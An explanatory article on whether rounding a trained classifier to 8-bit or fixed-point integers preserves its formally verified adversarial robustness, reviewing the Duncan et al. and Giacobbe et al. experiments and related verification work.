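# Does quantizing a neural network without retraining weaken its verified robustness?

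## Quantization, robustness and what a proof covers

Quantization converts the numbers inside a trained neural network, normally 32-bit floating-point values, into small integers, most often 8-bit ones. Engineers use it to fit networks into phones, sensors, robots and cars, where memory and power are scarce. In robustness verification, a program tries to prove that no small change to a given input can change a trained network's answer. The proof usually covers the original network, but the device runs the quantized one.

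Most of these networks are classifiers. A classifier passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which replaces a negative result with zero. The resulting values are called activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A full-precision network does these calculations in 32-bit floating point.

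### Rounding to a grid

The savings from smaller numbers are large. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, calculate that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for a network's values by a factor of 4 and the cost of its matrix multiplications by a factor of 16. The usual scheme, uniform quantization, lays an evenly spaced grid over part of the number line. It has three parameters: the scale $s$, which is the spacing of the grid; the zero-point $z$, which is the integer that stands for real zero; and the bit-width $b$, which fixes the number of grid points at $2^b$. A real number $x$ goes to an integer and back again by

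$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\big(\text{round}(x/s) + z;\ 0,\ 2^b-1\big), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z),$$

where clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above $2^b-1$ with $2^b-1$.

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives examples with scale $s = 0.1$, zero point $z = 10$ and $b = 8$ bits. The number 3.7 becomes 37 + 10 = 47 and comes back as exactly 3.7. The number 3.75 becomes 37.5, which rounds to 38, plus 10, which is 48. It comes back as 3.8, and the error of 0.05 is half the scale, the most that rounding alone can produce. The number 30 would need the integer 310, but the largest available is 255, so it is clipped to 255 and comes back as 24.5, an error of 5.5. A larger scale covers a wider range, so it clips fewer values but rounds the rest more coarsely.

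To run a quantized network, a device multiplies integers and adds the products in a wider register, typically 32 bits, so that the sum does not overflow. It then rounds the sum back to 8 bits before the next layer. Rounding the weights changes the network once, but rounding the activations happens at every layer, depends on the input, and turns a continuous function into a step function.

Small errors of this kind can change the predicted class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen show this with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. They round it to 4 bits with a scale of 1/15. For the input (0.7, 0), the first hidden neuron of the full-precision network computes 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.63 = 0. The classes score 0 and 0.01, so the network predicts the second class. After quantization, the weight 0.9 becomes 14/15 and the input 0.7 becomes 11/15. Their product is about 0.684.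 Adding the bias gives about 0.054, which rounds to 1/15, or about 0.067. The classes now score about 0.067 and 0.01, so the quantized network predicts the first class.

The change of class in this example depends on how ties are rounded. On the 4-bit grid, 0.7 falls at 10.5, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen round up to 11. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses the other common convention, which rounds ties to the even neighbour. That would give 10, the hidden neuron would return to zero, and the class would not change.

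### Rounding afterwards and training for it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a trained network's weights, and usually its activations, without further training. It normally leaves the biases at higher precision. The weights are known in advance, so choosing a grid for them needs no data. The activations vary with the input, so an engineer chooses their grids through calibration, which means running a few batches of sample inputs through the network and setting the range based on the values that occur.

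The choice of calibration method tends to matter much more at 4 bits than at 8. Nagel and colleagues rounded only the activations of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. At 8 bits accuracy went from 69.68% to 69.60%. At 4 bits it fell to 18.82% when the grid ran from the smallest recorded value to the largest, and to 31.40% when they chose the range to minimise the mean squared error. It fell only to 59.07% when they also set the last layer's range using cross-entropy, which gives more weight to the highest class scores. Many PTQ pipelines also adjust the weights before rounding them. With MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices, plain 8-bit rounding took accuracy from 71.72% to 0.12%, which is close to guessing. Rescaling the weights between neighbouring layers and absorbing large biases brought the 8-bit network back to 70.92%. The same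 network can therefore have very different 8-bit versions, and an experiment on PTQ tests a particular recipe for producing one.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) includes rounding in the training process. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights but computes each prediction with a rounded version. The slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent could not use it to update the weights. The usual remedy is to treat the slope as 1 when computing the gradient. Training then moves the master weights toward values at which the rounded network performs well.

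Quantization-aware training (QAT) is often the better method for accuracy at low bit-widths. But it changes the weights through further training as well as rounding, so comparing a verified network with its retrained successor mixes the two effects. The verification study *QVIP* (2022) reported that extra bits could greatly improve the robustness of networks from QAT but not of networks from post-training quantization (PTQ), while accuracy stayed about the same at every bit-width.

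### Local robustness and two kinds of accuracy

A network $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$, for a distance $\varepsilon$, if every input within that distance gets the same, correct class $c$:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Longrightarrow\ \arg\max_i f(x')_i = c.$$

The subscript ∞ denotes the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two inputs as the largest difference in any single coordinate. In an image, every pixel may therefore change at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$. An input $x'$ that violates the condition is called a counterexample, or adversarial example. Some studies use other norms, such as the Euclidean norm, and values of $\varepsilon$ in different norms are not directly comparable.

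Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust, so it can never exceed standard accuracy. Certified accuracy means little unless $\varepsilon$ and the verifier are stated, because an input counts against it if the proof fails for any reason.

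### How a verifier works

A verifier must account for infinitely many inputs, or at least too many to test one by one. One family of methods expresses the question as constraints and uses a solver to search the region for an input that the network misclassifies. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recall the argument that explains why this works and why it is slow. If we fix which ReLU neurons output zero and which pass their value on, the network becomes linear, and a linear program can quickly decide whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. But 100 neurons have $2^{100}$ patterns, and the problem as a whole is NP-complete. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable that is either 0 or 1 and lets the solver search the patterns. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers do something similar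 with logical formulas over numbers or bits.

Such a verifier is complete, meaning that given enough time it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reported an early result of this kind for a classifier trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and proved the classifier robust on the rest.

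Bound propagation takes much less computation. It starts with an interval for each input and computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer, wide enough to contain every value the neuron could take. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the network is robust there. For the full-precision toy network at the input (0.8, 0), with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and all inputs confined to the range from 0 to 1, the first hidden neuron lies between 0.045 and 0.155. The second copies the second input, so it lies between 0 and 0.05. The first class's score is the sum of the two neurons, so it lies between 0.045 and 0.205. The second class's score is the second neuron plus 0.01, so it lies between 0.01 and 0.06. These intervals overlap, so the bounds don't establish which class scores higher.

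In fact, the first class always scores at least 0.035 higher, because the second neuron contributes equally to both scores and cancels when we subtract them. Plain intervals don't track this shared term, but more elaborate shapes do, such as the zonotopes that Debbas and colleagues use. Training can also help. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general but tight for networks trained using those bounds.

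Branch and bound combines the two approaches. When quickly computed bounds don't settle a problem, it splits the problem into smaller ones, on which the bounds are tighter, and tries again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this year's winner uses bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

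Any verification method has three possible answers: robust, not robust (with a counterexample) and unknown. The answer is "unknown", with no attack found, when an incomplete verifier's bounds are too loose or a complete verifier runs out of time.

### Four outcomes for one input

A test input can be robust in both the original network and its quantized copy, lost by rounding (robust in the original only), gained by rounding (robust in the copy only), or robust in neither. All four cases occur in the toy network. When the second input is zero, the full-precision version switches from the second class to the first as the first input passes about 0.711, while the 4-bit version switches at 0.7. Which case applies depends on where the test input's neighbourhood lies relative to these two boundaries.

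| Input | ε | Correct class | Full-precision network | 4-bit network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.05 | first | robust | robust | robust in both |
| (0.7, 0) | 0.005 | second | robust | not robust | lost by rounding |
| (0.72, 0) | 0.01 | first | not robust | robust | gained by rounding |
| (0.715, 0) | 0.02 | first | not robust | not robust | robust in neither |

The 4-bit network gains robustness at (0.72, 0) because every input in that neighbourhood rounds to the same grid point, so the network gives them all the same class, which happens to be the right one. At (0.715, 0) both networks have counterexamples, but the sets differ. Moving the first coordinate to 0.705 makes the original network misclassify the input but not the 4-bit network, while moving it to 0.695 makes both misclassify it.

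Real classifiers have many more dimensions, but the possibilities are the same. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that quantization can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust, and that an attack on the real-valued network may fail on the quantized one even when both are vulnerable. How often each outcome occurs must be found by experiment, and standard accuracy is a poor guide because it is measured only on unperturbed inputs.

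### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Experiments on whether robustness "survives" quantization have asked different things:

1. Does the quantized network correctly classify the perturbed inputs that a verifier generated while checking the original?
2. Is the quantized network itself locally robust?
3. Can a verifier prove that it is?

Running the quantized network on the old test inputs is enough to answer the question about them, since the list is finite. Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020) measured this for 8-bit networks in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* and called the result relative robustness. Any failure is a counterexample and therefore conclusive, but passing every test is weaker evidence because the list can't cover every possible perturbation. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, letting each pixel move by at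 most one grey level up or down gives $3^{784}$ images, a number with 375 digits. The list was also built for the original network, whose decision boundary differs slightly from the quantized network's.

A quantized network's robustness depends on its integer arithmetic. Determining whether the network is robust for every input in a region requires a complete verifier and a bit-exact model, which reproduces each rounding and clipping step as the device performs it.

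A verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust, and there is some reason to expect this when the network is quantized. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that an ordinary ReLU neuron has two linear pieces, while an 8-bit one has $2^8$. Bound propagation also has to allow for an error of up to half a grid step whenever an activation might round either way, which widens the bounds.

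*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that a version of the verification problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and concluded that these networks are harder to verify than idealised ones. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the proof's specification language, which could constrain individual bits. They show that with linear specifications, the kind that expresses local robustness, verifying a quantized network is NP-complete, as it is for the original network. This result concerns the worst case, so either network could still be slower to verify in practice. A drop in certified accuracy after quantization may therefore mean either that the network is less robust or that a proof is harder to find.

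### Why a proof about real numbers does not cover integers

A robustness proof covers every input in a region, but only for one function. A typical verifier defines that function by the original weights and exact real-number arithmetic. The quantized network has different weights, and its output changes in steps rather than continuously, so it is a different function that the proof does not cover. Extending the proof to it requires an additional result, such as a bound showing that the two networks' scores differ too little to overturn the correct class's lead anywhere in the region.

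Strictly speaking, the proof does not cover the full-precision network as it runs, either. Floating-point arithmetic also rounds, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound it as deployed. They also built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular deployment environment triggers, and these misled every verifier they tested. In the competition rules, Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that they check counterexamples by running the network in floating point, although many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic.

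For 32-bit networks that nobody has tampered with, the gap between a proof in exact arithmetic and the behavior of the running network looks small. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for inputs that a formally verified, exact-arithmetic certifier had certified but that the running network classified inconsistently. Murray found such inputs, with perturbations of at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit and 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit. At the certifier's standard distances, which are far larger (0.141 to 0.3), a search of ordinary test images found no false certificate on the naturally trained 32-bit networks.

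This reassurance comes from the small size of the rounding errors, not from the proof. When Murray altered the digit classifier's biases to magnify its rounding errors, accuracy barely changed (98.33% against 98.40%) and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those approvals were false. Integer networks have large rounding errors by design. A 32-bit floating-point operation rounds to within about 6 parts in 100 million of its result, whereas an 8-bit grid rounds to within half a step out of 255, or about 0.2% of the whole range, at every layer.

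*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that integer sums come out the same in any order. The quantized network's behaviour is therefore easier to determine exactly than a floating-point network's. Although the quantized network is further from the function in the original proof, it is a better-defined target for a new one.

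### Verified first, deployed later

The obvious alternative is to verify the quantized network itself. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) hold that a guarantee of robustness requires this. Tools for this exist. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, for example, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a complete verifier, based on integer linear programming, for networks quantized with the machine-learning library PyTorch.

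Even so, in practice teams often verify a network before quantizing it. Duncan and colleagues consider a team that trains and verifies a network, then shrinks it for hardware that cannot hold the original. Alsmann and colleagues observe that the bit-width may depend on the hardware. One verified network can therefore have several quantized versions, and the person who imports it for a new chip may not be the person who verified it. Proving robustness again on the device itself is hardly practical, since the winning tool in the 2026 competition ran on a server with 128 gigabytes of memory and a 24-gigabyte graphics card, with up to six hours for each set of problems.

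A developer could run the new proof on a server before shipping, but the computation is demanding and the tools are limited. Mainstream verifiers represent networks over real numbers, and integer networks need a different representation. Debbas and colleagues describe the exact methods for quantized networks as computationally expensive and hard to scale. General-purpose software verifiers, which can analyse the code that will run, are less developed still. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 pieces of floating-point neural-network code. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%.

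Skipping the check can matter in the very applications that people verify. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and neural-network versions of it are among the oldest verification benchmarks. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that an 8-bit version could send an aircraft more than 13 miles from the path it would take under the full-precision network.

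## An 8-bit network tested on the images that verified its original

In an experiment published in September 2020, Duncan and colleagues set out to measure how much of a network's verified robustness remains after post-training quantization (PTQ). They rounded two verified image classifiers to 8 bits without retraining, whereas most earlier work on quantization and adversarial attacks had retrained the network for low precision. They then ran the quantized networks on the images that the verifier had generated while checking the originals.

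Both classifiers were small and fully connected. The one for MNIST digits had two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons each, and the one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had two hidden layers of 256. TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running networks on phones and similar devices, quantized both networks. Standard accuracy fell by 0.03% on MNIST and did not change on CIFAR-10.

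### How the Deep Learning Verifier covers a region

The verifier was the Deep Learning Verifier (DLV), which Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues designed to search the neighbourhood of an image exhaustively (*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2016). DLV replaces the neighbourhood with a finite set of points. It applies small fixed changes, called manipulations, one after another and checks the predicted class each time. A chain of images, each one manipulation away from the last, is called a ladder, and the ladders form a tree that branches until every path leaves the region. If the network gives every image in the tree the same class as the original, DLV reports the network safe at that input. Otherwise, the search ends with a counterexample.

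In Duncan and colleagues' experiment, a manipulation changes one pixel by a step δ of at most 1, where 1 is the difference between black and white. In a colour photograph, it changes one randomly chosen colour channel of the pixel. The radius r limits the Manhattan distance, the sum of the changes to all pixels. A radius of 10 allows about 10 flips from black to white, 40 changes of a quarter, or 640 changes of 1/64. Large steps produce a few obvious specks, while small steps produce a faint texture over much of the image.

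Checking the ladders proves robustness for the whole region only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that no change of class can go undetected between the two ends of a step. Huang and colleagues proved this and gave an example of what happens otherwise. They tested a two-input network at the nine points of a one-unit grid centred on (3.59, 1.11). All nine had the same class, but the region contained a change of class, which DLV found only after moving the search to the first hidden layer. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later work showed that a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, is enough to guarantee minimality. With δ = 1, though, a single step skips 254 shades of grey, so minimality is a strong assumption. "Verified" here means that DLV found no counterexample among the images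 it generated.

### Replaying the images

For each test image that the original network classified correctly, DLV either verified the network at that image or found a perturbed version that the network misclassified. When DLV verified the network, Duncan and colleagues saved all the perturbed images and ran the 8-bit network on them. If the 8-bit network classified every one correctly, they counted it as robust relative to the original at that test image.

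| Data set | Radius r | Step δ | Verified on the original | Passed by the 8-bit network | Lost | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1 | 2,323 | 2,312 | 11 | 99.53% |
| MNIST | 20 | 1 | 648 | 646 | 2 | 99.69% |
| MNIST | 20 | 1/4 | 3,282 | 3,239 | 43 | 98.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 1 | 1,814 | 1,797 | 17 | 99.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3/4 | 2,039 | 2,020 | 19 | 99.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 1/2 | 2,352 | 2,325 | 27 | 98.85% |
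| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 1/4 | 2,775 | 2,737 | 38 | 98.63% |

Relative robustness ranged from 98.63% to 99.69%, though the paper's conclusion gives the lower end as 98.07%, which matches none of the rows. Across all seven settings, the 8-bit networks failed in 157 of 15,233 cases, but the same test image can appear under several settings. In each failure, the quantized network misclassified only one of the saved images. Duncan and colleagues infer that the regions in which the two networks classify correctly largely overlap.

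Each of the 157 failures is a counterexample for the quantized network at an input where DLV had verified the original, so the verified robustness did not fully carry over, even at 8 bits and with accuracy almost unchanged. Nobody searched the quantized network for counterexamples of its own, so relative robustness is only an upper limit on the share of verified inputs at which that network is still robust. This experiment can't show how far below that limit the true share is, if at all.

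The replay may have missed failures, because the saved sets were small compared with the number of possible changes to an image. Duncan and colleagues report that the sets contained 7,119 to 19,801 images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so there are 306,936 ways to choose just two of them, and a radius of 10 with δ = 1 allows changes to about ten. Each recorded failure also involved only one misclassified image. A slightly different set could easily have missed that image, and some of the sets that recorded no failure may have missed one too.

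The verified inputs were also a favourable selection. With r = 20 and δ = 1, DLV verified only 648 digits, presumably those with the widest margins, and the 8-bit network lost 2 of them (0.31%). With δ = 1/4, an easier test, DLV verified 3,282 digits and the 8-bit network lost 43 (1.31%). The variation between settings is small in absolute terms, and Duncan and colleagues call it negligible, but it is what one would expect if rounding mostly endangers inputs with narrow margins. The selection was also uneven across digits. At r = 10 and δ = 1/2, the share of images for which DLV found a successful attack differed by 63.87 percentage points between the 1s and the 6s.

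Duncan and colleagues say they did not verify the quantized networks because, in the deployments they have in mind, quantization may happen while the system is running, and there may not be the resources to verify the result. That is true of some devices, but their experiment used fixed 8-bit networks, and in the same year Giacobbe and colleagues verified a quantized digit classifier exactly.

Searching for new counterexamples on the 8-bit network, without proving that none exist, would have taken less computation than verifying it. *DiverGet* (2022) describes two earlier tools, TensorFuzz and DiffChaser, that look for inputs on which a network and its quantized version disagree. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) showed, using networks retrained for low precision, that an attacker can construct images that the 8-bit version misclassifies but the original classifies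 correctly. There is no particular reason to expect such images in a list generated from the original alone.

Duncan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Both networks were plain multi-layer perceptrons, although preliminary trials with other architectures showed similar trends. DLV picks pixels at random, regardless of which ones matter to the digit, and alters the pixels around them, often drawing horizontal lines in the background. Duncan and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the experiment with other verifiers. They also propose studying whether imperceptible attacks transfer, because DLV's perturbations are easier to see than those in the recent attack literature.

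### Attacks that fail on the quantized network

In the second half of the experiment, Duncan and colleagues turned to inputs at which the original was not robust, and tested the 8-bit network on the perturbed images that had fooled the original. The results below are for radius 10 and four of the seven step sizes.

| Step δ | MNIST: inputs attacked successfully | Attack also fools the 8-bit network | CIFAR-10: inputs attacked successfully | Attack also fools the 8-bit network |
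|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 116 | 70 (60.34%) | 219 | 114 (52.05%) |
| 1/16 | 446 | 392 (87.89%) | 469 | 275 (58.64%) |
| 1/4 | 1,500 | 1,456 (97.07%) | 962 | 741 (77.03%) |
| 1 | 8,647 | 8,551 (98.89%) | 1,714 | 1,536 (89.61%) |

Sharp attacks on digits almost always transferred, while nearly half of the subtlest attacks on photographs did not. The original table's caption defines the percentage as the share of attacks that the quantized network classifies *correctly*, but by the paper's definitions, the table counts attacks that fool both networks. A reader relying on the caption would wrongly conclude that sharp attacks hardly ever transfer.

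The MNIST counts are also inconsistent. Every correctly classified image is either verified or successfully attacked, so the two counts should add up to the same total at every setting. On CIFAR-10 the totals are nearly equal, at about 4,070 of 10,000 test images, which implies a weak classifier with about 41% accuracy. On MNIST the totals are 10,970, 10,536 and 6,830, but the test set has only 10,000 images, so some of the counts must be wrong or come from different runs. The broad trend with step size appears on both data sets, but the exact MNIST percentages are less reliable.

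Duncan and colleagues conclude from the low transfer of subtle attacks that quantization can increase robustness and might serve as a defence, particularly against an attacker who does not know about it. This goes further than the evidence, because a failed transfer shows only that the quantized network classifies one particular image correctly, not every image in the region. In the toy example from the previous section, the input (0.715, 0) had one counterexample that fooled only the original network and another that also fooled the 4-bit network. Duncan and colleagues' scheme could count such an input as one where only the quantized network is robust, depending on which attack the verifier found.

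### A noise filter or a shifted boundary?

Duncan and colleagues suggest that reduced precision filters out subtle perturbations because rounding discards fine detail. Some later evidence fits this. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports replaying attacks on 32-bit networks against 16-bit and 8-bit versions. As the attacks grew stronger, the accuracy of the 32-bit and 16-bit networks declined smoothly, but that of the 8-bit network fell in steps, and only once the distortion passed a threshold. Rounding would produce this pattern, because it removes a change too small to reach the next grid point but enlarges one that just reaches it to a full grid step. The study also found that how well attacks transferred depended heavily on the combination of attack and network.

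The filter explanation is harder to defend for the DLV attacks. A step of 1/64 is about four grey levels out of 255, so an 8-bit grid over the input range would preserve it. Rounding in the hidden layers could still remove its effect, but the results for different radii don't support that. Duncan and colleagues argue that a larger radius overwhelms the filter by letting more pixels change. They cite the subtlest MNIST attacks, where transfer rose from 60.34% of 116 attacked images to 79.17% of 96 when the radius doubled. But across all 14 combinations of data set and step size, doubling the radius raised transfer in 4 and lowered it in 10, mostly by small amounts.

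A simpler explanation follows from how DLV searches. It applies one manipulation at a time and stops at the first image that changes class. The previous image was still classified correctly, so the attack lies at most one step beyond the decision boundary. With δ = 1/64 the attack is barely past the boundary, while with δ = 1 it may be well past. Quantization moves the boundary slightly, and the attack fails if the boundary moves outward past it. Huang and colleagues had already remarked that adversarial examples closer to the original image may transfer less well.

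The two explanations imply different transfer rates for very small steps. If a filter removed the perturbation completely, the quantized network would receive the unperturbed image, which it nearly always classifies correctly, so the transfer rate should approach zero. If the boundary is just as likely to move inward as outward, about half of the attacks lying right at the boundary should transfer. The subtlest CIFAR-10 attacks transferred at 52.05% with radius 10 and 52.68% with radius 20, close to the rate expected from a shifted boundary. This is only suggestive, since the MNIST rates were higher and Duncan and colleagues tried no step smaller than 1/64.

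Shifting the boundary does not defend the network, because it corrects some errors and introduces others. In the toy network, points between the old boundary and the new one move from the second class to the first, which corrects those that belong to the first class and misclassifies the rest. DLV's attacks on the original could reveal only the corrected points. Finding the new errors requires a search near the boundary among points the original classifies correctly, and the saved images were not chosen to lie there.

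Other experiments with PTQ confirm that the changes concentrate near the boundary. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) starts from the fact that if rounding changes no class score by more than η, an input whose correct class leads by more than 2η keeps its label. Likewise, an attack that puts a wrong class ahead by more than 2η still succeeds after rounding. Kiselev then rounded the weights of a small CIFAR-10 network to 6 bits. This changed 3.40% of the test predictions, and almost all the changes were in the fifth of images with the smallest gap between the top two scores, where 16.92% of predictions changed.

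Kiselev also found that the decision boundary can move without visibly affecting test results. An 8-bit version of a small digit classifier gave every test image the same label as the original did. But on a two-dimensional slice through the input space, about 43% of the grid cells crossed by either network's boundary were crossed by only one of the two.

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, used the same toolkit as Duncan and colleagues, TensorFlow Lite at 8 bits, on ResNet20, a deeper CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy moved by only 0.04 percentage points although 456 of 10,000 predictions changed, because it gained and lost nearly equal numbers of correct answers. On MNIST, only 4 to 14 predictions changed, depending on the network. The top class had a narrow lead on most of the inputs whose predictions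 changed, but on CIFAR-10 Hu and colleagues counted 226 disagreements in which it led by more than 0.95 in probability, all from the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite versions. Quantization can therefore change even confident predictions, which a slight shift of the boundary does not easily explain.

### Attacking the quantized network directly

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested directly whether quantization makes a network harder to attack, by attacking quantized networks that classify imagined movements from electrical recordings of the brain (EEG). Its attack, projected gradient descent, follows the slope of the network's error for 20 steps from several random starting points. Unlike DLV, the attack does not stop when the class first changes, so the altered inputs it produces can lie well beyond the boundary between classes.

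For a network called EEGNet, 8-bit PTQ left accuracy almost unchanged both on clean recordings (57.39% for the original and 57.42% for the quantized network) and under direct attack with ε = 0.005 (22.83% and 22.57%). Attacks made on the original reduced the quantized network's accuracy to 22.78%, so they were nearly as effective as attacks designed for it. Rehman and Shafique measure this with transfer efficiency, which is the accuracy lost to a transferred attack divided by the accuracy lost to a direct one. A value of 1 means that both attacks work equally well. The efficiency was 0.994 from the original to the quantized network and 0.997 in the other direction. For a second network, ShallowConvNet, the values were 0.979 and 0.996.

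The small shortfall in both directions undermines the idea that failed transfer is a sign of robustness, because each network would then count as more robust than the other. Neither network had such an advantage under direct attack, and Rehman and Shafique conclude that compression that preserves accuracy is not a defence. They made the comparison in a simulation of 8-bit arithmetic, then ran the networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded AI. The device's predictions on attacked recordings matched the simulation's 97.84% of the time for EEGNet and 94.98% for ShallowConvNet.

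*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tests adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one part of an image. The patches were made using a 32-bit network and tested on 8-, 4- and 2-bit networks from both PTQ and QAT. Low precision weakened attacks that spread small changes across the image, but patches remained highly transferable at every bit-width.

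## One digit classifier verified exactly at six to ten bits

Giacobbe and colleagues searched the whole region around each test image, whereas Duncan and colleagues replayed a saved list of images. Giacobbe and colleagues used the first complete verifier for networks quantized to several bits. They applied it to a digit classifier that they had quantized after training to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 bits, and ran another complete verifier on the full-precision original. This let them compare exact answers about the original and each quantized copy for every test image.

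### How a neuron computes in fixed point

The verifier covers a simpler form of quantization than the one with a calibrated scale and zero-point. A fixed-point number has $B$ bits in total, and the last $F$ of them represent the fraction, so the grid step is $2^{-F}$ throughout the network. A weight $w$ becomes the integer $\bar w = \text{round}(2^F w)$, and biases follow the same rule. Neuron $i$ then computes

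$$\bar x_i = \text{clamp}\Big(\bar b_i + \text{int}\big(2^{-F}\textstyle\sum_j \bar w_{ij}\,\bar x_j\big);\ 0,\ 2^F N\Big),$$

where a bar marks an integer, int drops the fractional part, and $N$ is an upper limit on the activation. Take $F = 2$, so that the step is 1/4, and a neuron with one input of 1.25, a weight of 0.7 and a bias of 0.5. As integers these are 5, 3 (because 2.8 rounds to 3) and 2.

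1. The neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the products. Here the sum is 3 × 5 = 15. Both factors carry a factor of 4, so 15 stands for 15/16.
2. It divides by $2^F$ to return to the original grid and drops the fraction: 15/4 = 3.75 becomes 3, which stands for 0.75.
3. It adds the bias: 3 + 2 = 5, which stands for 1.25.
4. It clamps the result between 0 and $2^F N$. With $N = 7$ the upper limit is 28, so 5 stays as it is.

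In real arithmetic the neuron would output 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.375. Rounding the weight up added about 0.06, and dropping the fraction subtracted about 0.19. The sum in step 1 has enough bits not to overflow, so once the weights and biases are on the grid, only the rounding in step 2 loses further precision.

The paper describes step 2 as rounding towards zero but implements it by shifting the bits to the right, which rounds down. The results can differ when the sum is negative. A sum of −15 would become −3 if rounded towards zero and −4 if rounded down. With a bias of 5, the neuron would then output 2 or 1, which stand for 0.5 and 0.25. A bit-exact proof therefore holds only for hardware that rounds in the same way as the model.

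### Why more bits can make a network less robust

Each extra fractional bit halves the grid step and with it the largest possible rounding error. The actual error on a particular number need not shrink, though, and it can change direction. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of 5/16, or 0.3125. Suppose that a classifier puts values above 0.3 in one class and values below 0.3 in another:

| Fractional bits | Grid step | 5/16 rounds to | Position relative to 0.3 |
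|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | above |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | below |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 = 0.375 | above |
| 4 | 1/16 | 5/16 = 0.3125 | above |

Only the two-bit version changes the class. The one-bit version's rounding error is three times as large, but in a direction that doesn't change the class. At three bits, 5/16 is halfway between 1/4 and 3/8, and the table uses 3/8. Rounding ties to the even neighbour would give 1/4 and also change the class at three bits, but one bit would still do better than two.

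In a real network, quantization might also move the threshold. Giacobbe and colleagues rule this out with a tiny network whose weights and biases are exact even with one fractional bit, so only the activations lose precision. Its second output copies the input. Its first output ignores the input and is computed from the constant 1/2, which the network multiplies by 3/2, subtracts from 1, multiplies by 3/2 again and then multiplies by 8. With three fractional bits, every step is exact, and the values are 1/2, 3/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 3. With two bits, 3/8 drops to 1/4 and the output is 2. With one bit, the first multiplication gives 1/2 instead of 3/4, and the output is 4.

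For an input of 3/2 with perturbations of up to 1, where the first output represents the correct class, the second output can reach 5/2. This is less than 3 or 4 but more than 2, so the network is robust with one or three fractional bits and vulnerable with two. For an input of 9/2 with perturbations of up to 2, where the second output represents the correct class, only the two-bit network is robust. The other two are vulnerable, but not to all the same attacks, since an input of 7/2 fools only the one-bit network.

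This makes it harder to choose a bit-width. A network that is robust within two grey levels is also robust within one, so *QVIP* finds the largest safe distance ε by binary search. A developer can't find the smallest safe bit-width in the same way, because a network proved robust at 8 bits may not be robust at 7 or 9.

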